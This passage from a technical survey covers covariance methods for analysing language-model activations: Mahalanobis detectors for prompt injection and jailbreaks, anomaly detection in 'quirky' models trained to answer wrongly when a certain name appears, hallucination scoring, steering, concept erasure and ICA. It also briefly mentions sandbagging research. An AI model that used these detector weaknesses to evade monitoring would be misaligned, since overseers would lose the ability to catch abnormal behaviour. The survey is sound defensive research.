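Here the version that models correlations only within a layer did best on AgentDojo itself. Across all five models and their datasets, Kawasaki and Lee found that the full covariance did best on the data it was trained on. The diagonal version transferred best on average, at 0.81, 0.86 and 0.84. The full version beat it on deepset with 0.94, although the paper's text describes the diagonal version as best on every target. The evidence is also thin, because it comes from one model and a dataset of 51 prompts before splitting.

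A two-head example shows how a correlation can mislead. Suppose both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in training, and attacks raise the first by 1 and the second by 0.5. The full inverse gives weights proportional to (0.55, −0.40). The second weight is negative even though attacks raise that feature, because the classifier uses the second head to cancel the noise the two share. The diagonal version gives (1, 0.5). For Gaussian features, the training AUROC is 0.83 with the full inverse and 0.73 with the diagonal version.

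If the heads are uncorrelated on new prompts, there is no shared noise to cancel, and the full version drops to 0.64 while the diagonal version rises to 0.79. If attacks on those prompts also raise the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 1, the negative term outweighs the positive one and the full version falls to 0.45, below chance. The diagonal version still scores 0.74. Several scores in the table are well below 0.5, which is consistent with such a reversal.

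Sampling noise makes this worse. With 336 features, a covariance estimated from fewer than 51 prompts has no variance in at least 286 directions, and the inverse gives those directions the most weight. Correlations don't explain all of the failure to transfer, since even the diagonal weights learned from AgentDojo had cosine similarities of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those learned from the other datasets.

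### Models with a second way of answering

A harder test is to detect that a model is answering abnormally when the question looks normal. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it names Bob. The paper fitted a Gaussian to the outputs of probes at every layer on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then used the Mahalanobis distance to tell hard questions with Bob in the prompt from hard questions with Alice.

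Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) applied the distance to the activations themselves in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They suspected that earlier detectors were only responding to the name, so they used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and tested on names not in the reference set. In almost every task, detection was no better and often much worse, which supports their suspicion.

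With the new names, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, but results varied widely by task. On arithmetic, the best detectors reached or came close to 1.0 on both models. On Llama, the average over all detectors was 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, although the model had learned the faulty rule for both tasks.

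More elaborate detectors didn't solve the problem. Scores from a nearest-neighbour method correlated at 0.97 with those from the Mahalanobis distance, and scores from sparse autoencoder features correlated at 0.99. The detectors mostly failed when the Alice and Bob activations were close together, with the squared distance between their means below 1% of the total variance. This suggests that the activations limited detection more than the scoring rule did.

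### Hallucinations

Researchers have also used the distance to detect *hallucinations*, answers that a model makes up, but this has mostly failed. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, measured how much the remaining answers improve when a score is used to discard the most doubtful ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect discarding and 0 is random discarding. One distance per answer, computed from the average of its tokens' activations, scored close to zero or below on nearly every dataset.

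Three changes helped: computing a distance for every token and then averaging, using middle layers, and estimating the mean and covariance only from answers known to be correct. The last change alone gave an improvement of 0.2 to 0.3 on two datasets. The experiments also included the *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the squared distance to a background dataset so that an activation that is unusual in general doesn't count as unusual for the task. Another method was a linear regression trained on the answer's probability and the distances from all layers.

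On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the regression with relative distances scored 0.82, while the answer's probability alone scored 0.41. Training the regression on other datasets instead lowered its MMLU score to 0.68. Its score on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 0.35 to 0.12, while the probability alone scored 0.28. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) goes further towards classification by using separate means and covariances for correct and incorrect tokens.

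The simple version also failed in a larger comparison. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on four datasets and three older models. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 settings. They suggest that a made-up answer comes from the same model as a correct one, so its activations need not be unusual. Poor estimation may have contributed, since they had only 1,000 training examples per dataset.

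Good results also need checking. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of six common test sets put both the correct and the made-up answer in the prompt. On one of these sets, comparing the two texts without access to the model gave an AUROC of 0.98. On answers that models had generated freely, every method without labels was near chance, including INSIDE, which samples several answers to the same question and averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues of their covariance. Two probes trained on labels reached an AUROC of about 0.91 on one of the two sets of free answers, but nothing worked on the other.

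### What a flag means

A flag means that the activation is unlike those from the reference prompts, but the distance doesn't show why. The cause could be a violation, a new topic, a different format or an unfamiliar name. The terms of the sum Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ show which directions contributed most, but the directions are unlabeled.

Min and colleagues' experiments show how much a flag depends on the reference prompts. When they hid malicious code in emails the model was reading, where code is out of place, the detector flagged every case on all four models. When they hid it in questions about code, the detector flagged 43% on Llama-3-8B. They also tested harmful requests without jailbreak wording, the framing that attackers use to get around a model's safety training. The detector flagged 27% of these on Llama-3-8B and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, so on the larger model a flag does little to distinguish a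 jailbreak from a plainly worded harmful request.

Johnston and colleagues found something similar when they split test questions by whether Alice and Bob would give the same answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.83 where the answers agreed and 0.79 where they differed. The detector was therefore reacting to the character named in the prompt, or to how the model works for that character, rather than to a wrong answer.

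False alarms limit how useful a flag is. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but also flags 15% of ordinary prompts, it produces about 150 false flags for each real one.

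## Comparing covariances between matched prompts

The directions behind a flag have no labels because the covariance describes a single set of prompts. A researcher can label a direction by recording activations for two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as true and false statements, and comparing the means, the covariance matrices or both. If the sets also differ in another respect, such as the true statements being longer, the resulting direction mixes truth with length.

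### The covariance-adjusted mean difference

The plain difference between the two means, m₁ − m₂, ignores how much the activations vary within each set. The adjusted version is

S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

where S is the covariance within the sets, as in Mohammad and Bayazıt's harm directions. Suppose that the mean difference is (1, 1) and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 0.25. The inverse divides each entry by its variance and gives (0.25, 4). The second coordinate gets 16 times the weight of the first, although the means differ equally in both, because activations from the same set scatter much less there. If the activations are Gaussian, a score along (1, 1) has an AUROC of 0.75 and a score along (0.25, 4) has 0.93, the highest possible.

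*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used both directions to tell true statements from false ones. They were about as accurate as logistic regression and had more influence on the model's outputs. The adjusted version is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936.

The inverse is harder to compute for attention heads when samples are small. Jiang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention*, concatenated the outputs of all heads in one layer before the projection, which gives 4,096 numbers in Llama3-8B. Because they had fewer than ten answers per question, they pooled the deviations of good answers over all questions to estimate a covariance S. They then inverted βS + (1 − β)diag(S), which shrinks the covariances between coordinates and keeps each coordinate's variance. The inverse defines an ellipsoid around the good answers to each question,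 and a small trained map moves activations towards it. The method beat several others on truthfulness. It doesn't use probes, but the map must be trained by gradient descent on labelled answers.

They move each question's centre away from the bad answers before computing the deviations. This works against the estimate's purpose because it adds variance in that direction, so the inverse covariance gives less weight to the direction that separates good answers from bad ones.

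### Detecting and steering

*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it generates text, usually by adding a vector, to change its output. Researchers often steer with the direction that best detects a concept. For example, *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) uses the difference between correct and fallacious reasoning, adjusted with a Ledoit-Wolf covariance.

The best detector may not be a good steering vector. In the example, the two sets differ equally in both coordinates, but the best detector, (0.25, 4), points almost entirely along the second. Multiplying it by the covariance converts it into (1, 1), the direction along which the sets differ.

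Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested the directions in between, using

(S + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

A small λ gives the adjusted direction, and a very large λ gives the plain mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the example, τ is 2.125, and the second coordinate gets 2.6 times the weight of the first at λ = τ, compared with 16 times at λ = 0.

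The experiments used true and false answers to trick questions, and positive and negative reviews, in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison, they steered with each direction just hard enough to change the model's next-word predictions on neutral text by a fixed amount. Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the plain mean difference. Steering was best between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector moved the model's answers only 21% to 64% as far as steering with the plain mean difference.

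For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. That gain shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for estimating and for steering. The difference between the best direction for detecting and the best for steering was more robust, appearing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

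Setting λ = τ corresponds to a shrinkage weight α of 0.5, while the best range for steering corresponds to α between 0.91 and 0.997. Ledoit and Wolf designed their formula to estimate the matrix accurately, which gives no reason to expect an α that high, so a researcher who wants to steer should test much heavier shrinkage than the formula gives.

Detectors also transferred between models better than mean differences did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. A mapped detector kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own detector, while a mapped mean difference had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference.

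### Erasing a concept

A researcher can also remove a concept from the activations and see what changes. The standard closed-form method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives the formula for a concept with a numerical value. For a yes-or-no concept it reduces to

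r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − m) / (wᵀδ), where δ = m₁ − m₂ and w = S⁻¹δ

and m is the overall mean. LEACE thus uses both directions from the last section. It reads the concept along w, the best detector, and subtracts it along δ, the mean difference.

Suppose the two sets in the example are equally large and have means (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). LEACE moves both means to (0, 0). Deleting each activation's component along (1, 1) would do the same, but move the activations by an average squared distance of 2.63, compared with 0.97 for LEACE. LEACE makes the smallest change of any affine map (a linear map plus a constant) that removes the covariance between the activations and the concept. After LEACE is applied, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower squared error than a constant guess.

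This guarantee is exact only for the data used to estimate the mean and covariance. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, fitted LEACE to 120 activations per case, for seven traits such as sycophancy in three models. New probes then averaged 66% accuracy on unseen examples, down from 89% but above the 50% expected by chance. Estimation error could explain the remaining accuracy above chance, because there were only 120 samples in more than a thousand dimensions.

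The guarantee also covers only linear predictors. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier still recovered a concept from 300-dimensional embeddings 84.5% of the time after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before. A nonlinear method, FaRM, lowered this to 53.7%, but it reduced the embeddings to 264 dimensions and lowered accuracy on their intended task by about two points.

Later layers can rebuild what LEACE removes. In the astronomy model, the erased quantity was nearly as easy to decode after one attention block as before the erasure. So if erasing a concept leaves the output unchanged, that is weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

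Erasing a subspace tests whether the model uses it. A covariance alone cannot show this, because two sets of activations may differ along a direction that has no effect on the output. Only changing the activations and running the rest of the model can reveal whether the direction matters. The test also needs controls. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased negation from BERT one layer at a time. The distance between matched sentences shrank by 3% at layer 3 and by 10% at layer 11, while random erasures of the same size changed it by at most 0.3%. The paper also ran 11 checks that erasure affected only the intended concept. Three failed, one of them because BERT scored 96.3% on the task, which left no room to detect a drop.

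A second control is to test an ability that the erasure should not affect. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased information about syntax and then tested single-word translation, which needs no syntax. Performance fell only slightly.

### Contrasting queries with keys

A difference between means cannot show which parts of two vectors depend on each other. Attention depends on this relationship through the dot product of a query and a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, February 2026) presents a method for finding which features of the query and key produce a match.

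The method needs a feature chosen in advance. For each query q, the researcher finds a positive key k⁺ that matches the query on the feature and a negative key k⁻ that does not, and keeps everything else the same. The researcher then computes

C⁺ = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ, C⁻ = average of q(k⁻)ᵀ, ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Each matrix has one row per query coordinate and one column per key coordinate, so it is 128 by 128 for a head in Llama-3.1-8B. Whatever the two conditions share cancels in the contrastive covariance, ΔC. The method does not subtract means, and Lee and colleagues note that they use "covariance" informally.

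The last step is a singular value decomposition, ΔC = UΣVᵀ. The number of leading singular values whose squares add up to 99% of the total estimates the feature's rank r, the number of dimensions it occupies. The first r columns of U span the feature's subspace in the queries, and the first r columns of V span its subspace in the keys. The individual columns need not be separate features.

A toy task shows why this works. Each of 16 items has two hidden variables, z₁ and z₂, which are lists of r₁ and r₂ entries equal to 1 or −1. Random matrices A₁ and A₂ embed them in a 32-dimensional vector along with a label and noise. A selector vector contains the same z₁ and z₂ as one of the items, embedded by different random matrices B₁ and B₂. A single trained attention head has to find that item and output its label. If the noise is ignored, the contrast for z₁ is

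ΔC = W_Q B₁ (E[zzᵀ] − E[zz′ᵀ]) A₁ᵀ W_Kᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, z is the query's value of z₁, and z′ is a different value. The terms for z₂ are the same in both conditions and cancel.

If r₁ = 3, z has eight possible values. The average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix I, and the average of zz′ᵀ over the seven other values is −I/7, so the bracket equals (8/7)I. ΔC then has rank 3, unless the head's matrices discard some of z₁.

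Lee and colleagues trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions and varied r₁ and r₂. The method recovered both ranks correctly as long as r₁ + r₂ was below the head's dimension. For a head with 16 dimensions and r₁ = 3, the queries and keys in the recovered subspace formed the eight corners of a cube, with matching queries and keys at the same corners.

### Swap tests

To test whether the head used these subspaces, they took the keys of the correct item and a randomly chosen one, and swapped only the parts that lay in a recovered subspace. Swapping the subspaces of z₁ and z₂ together moved all of the attention from the correct item to the other. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. This control becomes less informative as r₁ + r₂ approaches the head's dimension, because a random swap then exchanges nearly the whole key.

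They then applied the method to *filter heads* in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. They chose the three heads that did this most strongly on 2,000 prompts. The query came from the last token, the positive keys from items in the category, and the negative keys from the other items. ΔC had rank 1 for each of five categories, giving five directions. Swapping keys within these directions shifted attention from an item in the requested category to one in another, far more than swapping within five random directions did. Some attention did not move, so the heads also use something outside these directions.

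ΔC may have rank 1 because of the prompt design. If the query is nearly the same in every prompt that asks for fruits, ΔC is close to m_q(m₊ − m₋)ᵀ, where m_q is the mean query and m₊ and m₋ are the mean positive and negative keys. This product has rank 1 however many dimensions the head uses to represent fruits. Subtracting the mean query before computing ΔC would show whether anything remains beyond this term.

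The second application was *binding*, how a model keeps track of what belongs with what. The prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. A head can find the box from the object's position in the list or from its identity. The negative keys for position came from the other boxes, and those for identity came from the box that would be correct if the prompt had asked about a different object. In nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, the position subspace usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity subspace rank 9 or 10. These ranks levelled off as the number of objects grew, so they are probably not artefacts of the number chosen. Swapping either subspace moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same rank had a negligible effect.

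Lee and colleagues also ran the swaps for both applications on Qwen 3-4B Instruct, but they discuss only the Llama results in detail.

Because the attention score is linear in the query, the researchers could split each score into a part from position, a part from identity and a remainder. In one example, a head relied more on identity than on position. If the position and identity subspaces overlap, the split depends on which one the researchers remove first.

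The toy task exposes two weaknesses in the method. First, when r₁ + r₂ exceeds the head's dimension, the head stores both variables in overlapping directions (*superposition*), and the method recovers the wrong ranks. It is unknown how often this happens in real models. Second, the experimenter defines the feature, so the method can't find one that nobody thought to contrast. Even when the toy head had enough dimensions for both variables, it treated the entries of z₁ as independent components, while the method returned them as one feature.

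*PRISM-Δ* (2026) uses a similar difference to steer a model's attention toward a highlighted part of its prompt. It found that subspaces computed separately for the positive and negative conditions overlapped, and that the difference isolated what distinguished the two conditions.

### Contrastive subspaces for steering

Steering with a plain mean difference also adds whatever else distinguishes the two sets of prompts. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, published in October 2026, use a contrast between matrices to remove it. They need prompts for the target concept and for several other concepts, and compute:

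1. the mean of each concept's activations, and the average of these means, μ;
2. for each concept, the second-moment matrix of its activations after subtracting μ;
3. the target's matrix minus r times the average of the other concepts' matrices;
4. the k leading eigenvectors of the result;
5. the difference between the target's mean and μ, projected onto those eigenvectors.

The last vector is the steering vector. Suppose the activations have a scatter of 9 along a topic direction for every concept. Along another direction, the scatter is 4 for the target concept and 0.5 for the others. With r = 1 and no covariance between the two directions, the difference is 0 along the topic direction and 3.5 along the other, so the method keeps the other direction even though the activations vary more along the topic direction.

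One test of this used data with a planted confound, in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Steering with the unprojected difference from μ scored 0.306 on this data, down from 0.565 on balanced data, and the vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction. The projected vector had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, which is 88% of its score on balanced data. Deleting the topic direction, which requires topic labels, gave 0.583.

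The main comparison covered three models, four benchmarks and six other steering methods, and the new method beat all six in all 12 settings. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench, which covers many specific concepts, runs from 0 to 2, and the others run from 0 to 100:

| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
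| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Leading principal directions | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT (a fitted map per coordinate) | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive covariance | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, the method beat the next best steering method by 48% to 70% across the three models, but asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. The personality and emotion scores count only steering strengths at which the text stayed fluent and relevant, so the gains on those scores did not come from stronger steering at the expense of quality. Human raters ranked five of the methods, including no steering, in the same order as the automatic judge.

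The method needs labels but no gradient descent. The results above come from choosing k and r separately for each concept. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, it beat the other steering methods in 10 of the 12 settings.

In 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 93% to 80%. It fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 36% to 10% with the plain mean difference.

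Sadeghi and Becker found that adjusting for covariance hurts steering, but they used the inverse covariance, which amplifies directions in which activations hardly vary. The projection behind these gains only removes directions from the mean difference, without rescaling the rest. It also needs no inverse, so it works even if the covariance matrices are singular, though estimating them accurately still takes enough samples.

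### Conceptors

A *conceptor* replaces the steering vector with a matrix. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compute

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

from the second-moment matrix R of the activations for 100 pairs of contrasting sentences, such as positive and negative ones. If R has the eigenvalue σ along a direction, C multiplies that direction by σ/(σ + α⁻²). With α = 10, a direction with σ = 1 keeps 99% of its size, one with σ = 0.01 keeps half, and one that the sentences never use disappears. During generation, the model's activation z becomes either βCz or a mixture of z and Cz.

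They compared conceptors with two vectors, the mean of the training sentences ("Addition") and that mean minus the mean of random sentences ("DiffMean"). The score is the share of prompts on which a classifier rated the steered text higher on the concept than the original, so 0.50 means no effect. These are the results on 500 new prompts:

| Model and method | Sentiment | Politics | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
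| Gemma-2-2B, conceptor | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Addition | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, conceptor | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Addition | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.02, so the effect on sentiment is clear. However, the conceptor's scores of 0.53 and 0.54 on the smaller model are within two standard errors of no effect. The vectors are also weak baselines, because both pool the positive and negative sentences instead of taking the usual difference between opposite sets, which Sadeghi and Becker found to steer well.

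The conceptor mixture of z and Cz produced degenerate text in 13% of the configurations tried, compared with 30% for DiffMean and 58% for addition. Replacing z entirely with Cz raised the conceptor rate to 38%. The degenerate text was mostly repetitive and much longer than normal.

It is less clear that the matrix captures the concept. In the Gemma models at α = 10, the factors σ/(σ + α⁻²) summed to 196–198 on average across layers, and the maximum for 200 sentences is 200. The conceptor was therefore close to a projection onto the full span of the sentences' activations, which also reflects their grammar and style. A conceptor built from 200 unrelated sentences would be a useful control.

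Razdan and Balamurugan ran a different control on a method that uses the complement, I − C, to suppress a trait. It changes an activation h to

m + β(I − C)(h − m)

where m is the mean activation for the trait. This formula has three parts that could change the model's behaviour, namely the centre m, the gain β and the matrix C. They compared the full formula with a version that left out C and kept the other two.

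At α = 0.05 and β = 2, settings taken from earlier work, the matrix changed the activations very little. It could shrink a direction overall only if the variance there exceeded 400, and none came close, so the formula meant to suppress a trait stretched every direction by a factor of at least 1.66. Over 480 pairs of responses from three models, the average effect of C on the strength of the trait ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points out of 100, and all 12 confidence intervals included zero. The texts still differed in 285 of the pairs, because a tiny change in an activation can alter one word and everything after it.

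This does not rule out an effect at other settings. At α = 2, the matrix's contribution to the activations was 53% to 130% as large as the shift without it, but they did not generate any text at that value.

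## What a covariance cannot show

Many of the doubtful results so far can be explained by small samples, outliers and missing controls, which better experiments could fix. Other limits would remain even if a researcher knew the covariance matrix S exactly. S depends on the choice of coordinates, many different sets of features produce the same S, a direction with high variance may have little effect on the output, and S describes only the prompts used to compute it.

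### Coordinates

At the end of a simplified language model, the unembedding matrix U multiplies the final activation h to give a score for every token. For any invertible matrix G, replacing h with Gh and U with UG⁻¹ leaves every prediction unchanged, because UG⁻¹Gh = Uh. Each activation's deviation from the mean is also multiplied by G, so the covariance S becomes GSGᵀ. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves this invariance and points out that whitening the activations is one such change of coordinates.

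The covariance in the earlier example, with rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), has a variance of 6 along (2, 1) and 1 along (1, −2). Let G shrink (2, 1) by a factor of 6 and leave (1, −2) alone. The variance along (2, 1) falls to 6/36 = 1/6, so the share of the variance along (1, −2) rises from 14% to 86%. A researcher would now report (1, −2) as the leading direction, although the model makes exactly the same predictions. More generally, G = T^½S^(−½) turns any invertible covariance S into any other invertible covariance T.

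Real transformers allow less freedom, because they normalise the stream before using it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, its *gain*. Stretching one direction changes the vector's length, and so the result of the division, but a rotation does not. *ARO* (2026) describes the remaining symmetry, in which rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream leaves the model's function unchanged. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) obtains this symmetry for the older LayerNorm by moving its gains and its subtraction of the average entry into neighbouring weight matrices. Multiplying everything written to the stream by one constant also changes almost nothing, since the normalisation divides it out, so only the relative sizes of the variances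 matter.

The gains further restrict which rotations are allowed. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains stay in the normalisation layers, an RMSNorm model allows only rotations that reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm models allow only reordering and flipping all the signs together. Random permitted changes changed the scores of seven models by at most 0.00013, while flipping individual signs in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed its scores by 106.

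The table shows which quantities stay the same under each kind of change:

| Quantity | Any invertible change | Rotation | Reordering and sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of S, full Mahalanobis distance, canonical correlations | Same | Same | Same |
| Eigenvalues, effective rank, cosines, ridge and Ledoit-Wolf distances | Different | Same | Same |
| Variance of one coordinate, diagonal estimate, correlation matrix | Different | Different | Same, with new labels |

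Effective ranks of the residual stream therefore do not change under the coordinate changes that a normal transformer allows, though they still depend on the prompts. The diagonal distance and the correlation matrix do depend on the coordinates that training happened to produce, which matters most when comparing models. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from the same base keep their coordinates almost perfectly, so a researcher can compare their covariances entry by entry. Between separately pretrained models, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had a stable counterpart.

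Attention-head outputs before the projection have no such protection. A head's attention weights depend on its queries and keys but not on its values, and most models have no normalisation between the value matrix and the output projection. Multiplying the value matrix by any invertible G and the head's part of the output projection by G⁻¹ therefore leaves the model's output unchanged. If a head's output has two independent coordinates of equal variance, choosing G to stretch one by a factor of 100 makes the length of the head's output depend almost entirely on that coordinate.

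The work on synergy between heads used these lengths, so its correlations could change without any change in what the model computes. Canonical correlations avoid this problem only if the researcher keeps every direction. The study of sandbagging kept only the leading directions, which depend on G. Measuring lengths after the projection would be safer, because every invertible G cancels there.

### Features

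The covariance of a layer's activations does not determine its features, meaning the separate properties the layer encodes, although the principal directions are often treated as features. Suppose x = As, where s is a list of independent features with variance 1 and the columns of A are the directions that represent them. The covariance of x is AAᵀ. For any rotation Q, the same activations also equal (AQᵀ)(Qs). The rotated features Qs are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and AQᵀ(AQᵀ)ᵀ = AAᵀ, so the covariance is the same for every choice of Q.

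Features pointing in different directions can produce the same covariance. If two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and lie along the coordinate axes, the activations are the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1). Rotating the features by 45 degrees moves the activations to (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). Both sets of points have the identity matrix as their covariance. But the coordinates are independent only in the first set, since in the second, one coordinate is zero exactly when the other is not.

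Unequal variances would make the eigenvectors unique, but they still might not be the feature directions. For example, if the feature directions are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the covariance has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its leading eigenvector is about (1, 0.62), which lies between the two feature directions.

The best solution is to use more than the covariance. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) first whitens the activations, which uses all the information in S but leaves an unknown rotation. It then looks for the rotation that makes the distribution along each axis as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a standardised variable, minus 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian. In the example, it is −2 along a true feature and −1 at 45 degrees, so ICA finds the right axes. If the features were Gaussian, excess kurtosis would be 0 in every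 direction, and no method could find the axes from the activations alone.

Liu and Han ran ICA on their million activations per layer, without training a dictionary. A few slowly converging components could make a whole layer fail, so they also accepted a layer if 95% of its components had converged. This made 10 of GPT-2's 12 layers usable. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

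Human annotators examined 50 components drawn at random from each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They labeled 127 of the 150 with high confidence and could not interpret 8. They also tested labels on new prompts. One GPT-2 component scored −22.4 at the word "after" in a sentence about finishing homework, and −1.0 with "when" in its place.

Liu and Han picked the few components that best separated a topic from others and trained a small classifier on them. ICA components, which use information beyond the covariance, consistently did better than principal directions, which depend on the covariance alone. They were also competitive with sparse autoencoders.

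ICA finds at most as many directions as there are coordinates, so it cannot recover every feature if a layer stores more features than that in overlapping directions. It cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite, so annotators have to label the two sides separately. The search may also favour narrow features. Components with high kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between kurtosis and context length of −0.41 to −0.50. A feature that depends on the subject of a whole document may look more Gaussian and be harder to find.

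### Dependence among three variables

Let a and b be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let c = ab. Then c is −1 exactly when a and b differ, so it is their exclusive-or in a different notation. All three variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Since a² = 1, the product of a and c is b, so their covariance is the mean of b, which is 0. The covariance of b and c is 0 for the same reason. The covariance matrix of the three is therefore the identity, as if they were independent, although any two of them determine the third.

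No pairwise statistic would find the dependence, because each pair is independent. A least-squares linear fit that predicts c from a and b would give both a weight of zero. The Gaussian formula gives zero mutual information between c and the pair (a, b), but the true value is 1 bit. This dependence is also the standard example of pure synergy, so a synergy score computed from a covariance matrix cannot detect the clearest case of synergy.

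The average of the product abc does reveal the dependence, since it is 1 here and would be 0 if the variables were independent. But 4,096 coordinates form about 11.4 billion triples of different coordinates, compared with 8.4 million distinct entries in the covariance. Testing every triple takes a lot of computation, and chance alone would produce many large values. A researcher who suspects a particular interaction can test it with little computation by adding the product as an extra variable.

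Treating uncorrelated quantities as independent causes errors in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines an earlier method for estimating how often a model will choose a very unlikely token. The method whitens n activations, splits each into a part along the direction that favours the token and a remainder, and combines every first part with every remainder to make n² artificial activations. This would be valid if the two parts were independent, but whitening makes them only uncorrelated. Parulekar and Liu found that the method mostly overestimates the probability of rare events.

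### Importance

Variance also does not show whether the model uses a direction. In the simplified model above, if U gives zero weight to one direction of the final activation, the activation can vary along that direction by any amount without changing the predictions. Hong gives an example in which this variation grows at every token while the predictions remain optimal.

In earlier layers, later blocks may use the direction, so its importance depends on the rest of the network. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, measured both quantities. Removing a direction u of length 1 from an activation x changes it by −(uᵀx)u. To a good approximation for small changes, the average effect on the model's predictions is

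½ (uᵀMu)(uᵀHu)

where M is the second-moment matrix of the activations and H is a matrix of the output's sensitivity to changes at that layer. The effect is measured as KL divergence, the usual distance between two sets of probabilities. Suppose one direction has a second moment of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.001, and another has 0.1 and 10. The products are 0.1 and 1, so removing the second direction does ten times the damage, although it has a thousandth of the second moment.

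SliceGPT, an earlier method for shrinking models, deletes the directions with the smallest second moment. Thrash and colleagues instead deleted directions for which both M and H were small. When each method removed 30% of the stream's dimensions from Llama-3.2-3B, the KL divergence from the original model was 1.58 for SliceGPT and 0.94 for theirs. Perplexity was 57 for SliceGPT and 30 for theirs, against 12 for the full model. Average accuracy on their benchmarks differed much less, at 47.4% and 49.4%, against 60.6% for the full model. Both methods badly damaged the model, but sensitivity clearly added information that the activations lacked.

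Pairing the matrices also helps with the problem of coordinates. When the activations change by G, M becomes GMGᵀ and H becomes G⁻ᵀHG⁻¹. Their product becomes G(MH)G⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as MH. A spectrum of MH therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates, while the spectrum of either matrix alone does. (Thrash and colleagues use a weighted sum of M and H to find their directions, and that sum does depend on them.)

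The estimate averages the sensitivity over tokens before combining it with M, so it misses directions that matter only on the tokens where they are active. It also ignores interactions between tokens and between layers. Deleting a direction and running the model, as in the tests of erased concepts, is a more direct check of whether it matters.

### Memorised text and general computation

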